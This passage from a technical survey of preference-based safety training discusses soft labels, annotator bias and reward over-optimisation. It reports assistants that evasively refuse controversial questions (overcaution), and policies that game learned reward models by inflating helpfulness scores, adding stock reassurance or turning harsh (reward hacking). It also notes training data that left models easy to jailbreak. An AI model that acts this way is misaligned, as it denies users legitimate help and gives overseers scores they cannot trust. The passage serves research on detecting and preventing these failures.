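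$$s_A - s_B = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The best gap between the scores is 0.41 for $q$ = 0.6 and 4.60 for $q$ = 0.99. A hard label of 1 has no best gap, because the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart. Hard labels therefore push the scores apart as strongly for a pair that the annotator found almost even as for a clear case.

When the labelling model reasoned step by step before choosing, it usually committed to one option, and its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 per cent. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a set range to the nearest end of that range. A range of 20 to 80 per cent improved results slightly, and one of 40 to 60 per cent improved them further. Without clamping, the policies learned to give more extreme responses.

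Clamping makes labels less extreme without making them more fine-grained. If nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, nearly all the clamped labels still took one of two values, 0.4 or 0.6, so the benefit must have come mostly from the smaller score gaps. GRPO's normalisation would cancel part of that benefit.

Deng and colleagues tested soft labels in DPO training with Llama-2-7B. After plain DPO, an average of 25.7 per cent of answers were unsafe across three benchmarks and two safety classifiers. Rebuilding the pairs from the model's own answers, ranked by a small scorer, lowered this to 22.8 per cent. The full method, which also softens the labels by weighting each pair by the scorer's confidence, lowered it to 21.4 per cent, so about two thirds of the improvement came from better pairs. On one benchmark, Llama Guard 2 flagged more answers with the softer labels (25.3 per cent)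 than without them (16.1 per cent).

### Annotators who preferred evasive answers

A reward learned from comparisons can reflect only the preferences that annotators apply. In earlier work at Anthropic, an assistant trained on crowdworkers' comparisons often refused controversial questions and, after one objectionable request, could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues attribute this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive responses to harmful prompts. Workers were told only to choose the more harmless answer, which probably favoured canned refusals. Bai and colleagues add that the data collection may have contributed, because it asked workers to pick the more harmful reply at each step.

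For the 2022 evaluations, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless answers. By this standard, the policy trained on the old comparisons scored worse on harmlessness late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. Over the same period, a separate model trained to predict people's absolute harm ratings from 0 to 4 scored the policy as increasingly harmless. The two results differed because only the comparisons took thoughtfulness into account.

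The Constitutional AI policies were almost never evasive. A language model made the comparisons used to train them, and some of the principles it applied discouraged overreacting and accusing the user. But the policies had first been trained on rewritten answers that engaged with the user and gave reasons for objecting. Part of the improvement may come from that earlier training rather than from the comparisons, as with the supervised safe answers in Beacon.

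Asking separately about helpfulness, as Dai and colleagues did, leaves the preference for refusals in the harmlessness rankings but gives the developer a second score to counterbalance it.

### Consistent errors and surface cues

Annotators also make mistakes, and a few consistent mistakes can matter more than many random ones. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They then searched the models for interpretable features that differ between chosen and rejected answers, and used them to find the pairs from which the models learned the most about safety.

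Reversing the labels of well under 1 per cent of the pairs, all from this group, clearly lowered the reward models' safety scores but barely changed their scores for general chat. Reversing the same number of labels at random had almost no effect on safety scores. Removing the few per cent of pairs that looked least consistent with safety raised the scores slightly.

Random mistakes by tired annotators therefore do less damage than a shared habit on one kind of prompt, such as always preferring the evasive reply. A developer who checks only general chat quality may not notice the problem. The experiment measures the reward models' accuracy, but the harm to a policy trained on them could be larger or smaller.

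The choice of answers to compare can also introduce misleading cues. If every chosen answer comes from a stronger model and every rejected one comes from the model in training, the policy can tell them apart by style alone. If it uses style to score chosen answers 5 points higher than rejected ones, the loss falls to 0.007, and training looks almost finished even though the policy has learned nothing about harm.

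*More is Less* (2025) reports this pattern. Training on pairs that combined outside answers with the model's own quickly lowered the loss but left the model easy to jailbreak. Pairs made only from the model's own answers consistently protected it better. General abilities differed little between the two kinds of data, so the problem was mostly specific to safety. The surface-pattern explanation is an interpretation, but it fits the gain Deng and colleagues got from rebuilding their pairs.

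### Policies exploit preference scores too

Policies can also over-optimise scores learned from comparisons, as Kim and colleagues found with Safe RLHF. When they scored its answers with reward and cost models nearly identical to the ones used in its training, Safe RLHF got the maximum of 10 for helpfulness, about twice the score of a DPO model trained purely to be helpful. With a later reward model from the same project, trained on data from all three rounds, Safe RLHF scored less than half as much as the DPO model, which means that much of its apparent helpfulness was specific to the reward model used in its training.

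In safety training, a policy that exploits the reward can appear to behave well. Bai and colleagues found that policies trained for too long became overly harsh towards users, or added stock reassurance to most answers to hostile prompts, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". A preference model that has learned to score kind answers higher may keep rewarding kind phrases wherever they appear.

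In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) list overcautious answers and answers that imitate a good style without the substance among the common results of exploiting a reward model. They attribute these results to reward models learning features unrelated to what people wanted, such as length. Their own reward model compresses each answer into a small internal representation, and is trained to keep the information that predicts the annotators' choice and discard the rest.

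In that representation, answers that exploit the reward lie far from the answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning, while improved answers stay close. Miao and colleagues found this with four language models and 15 datasets, using GPT-4 to identify the exploiting answers. They penalize this distance in the reward and track the share of outliers during training as a warning sign. Unlike a KL penalty, this lets the policy change its wording freely as long as the representation stays close to those of its earlier answers. But if the policy used to comply with harmful requests, a proper refusal may also be far from its earlier answers, so a developer would have to check that the penalty doesn't discourage refusals.
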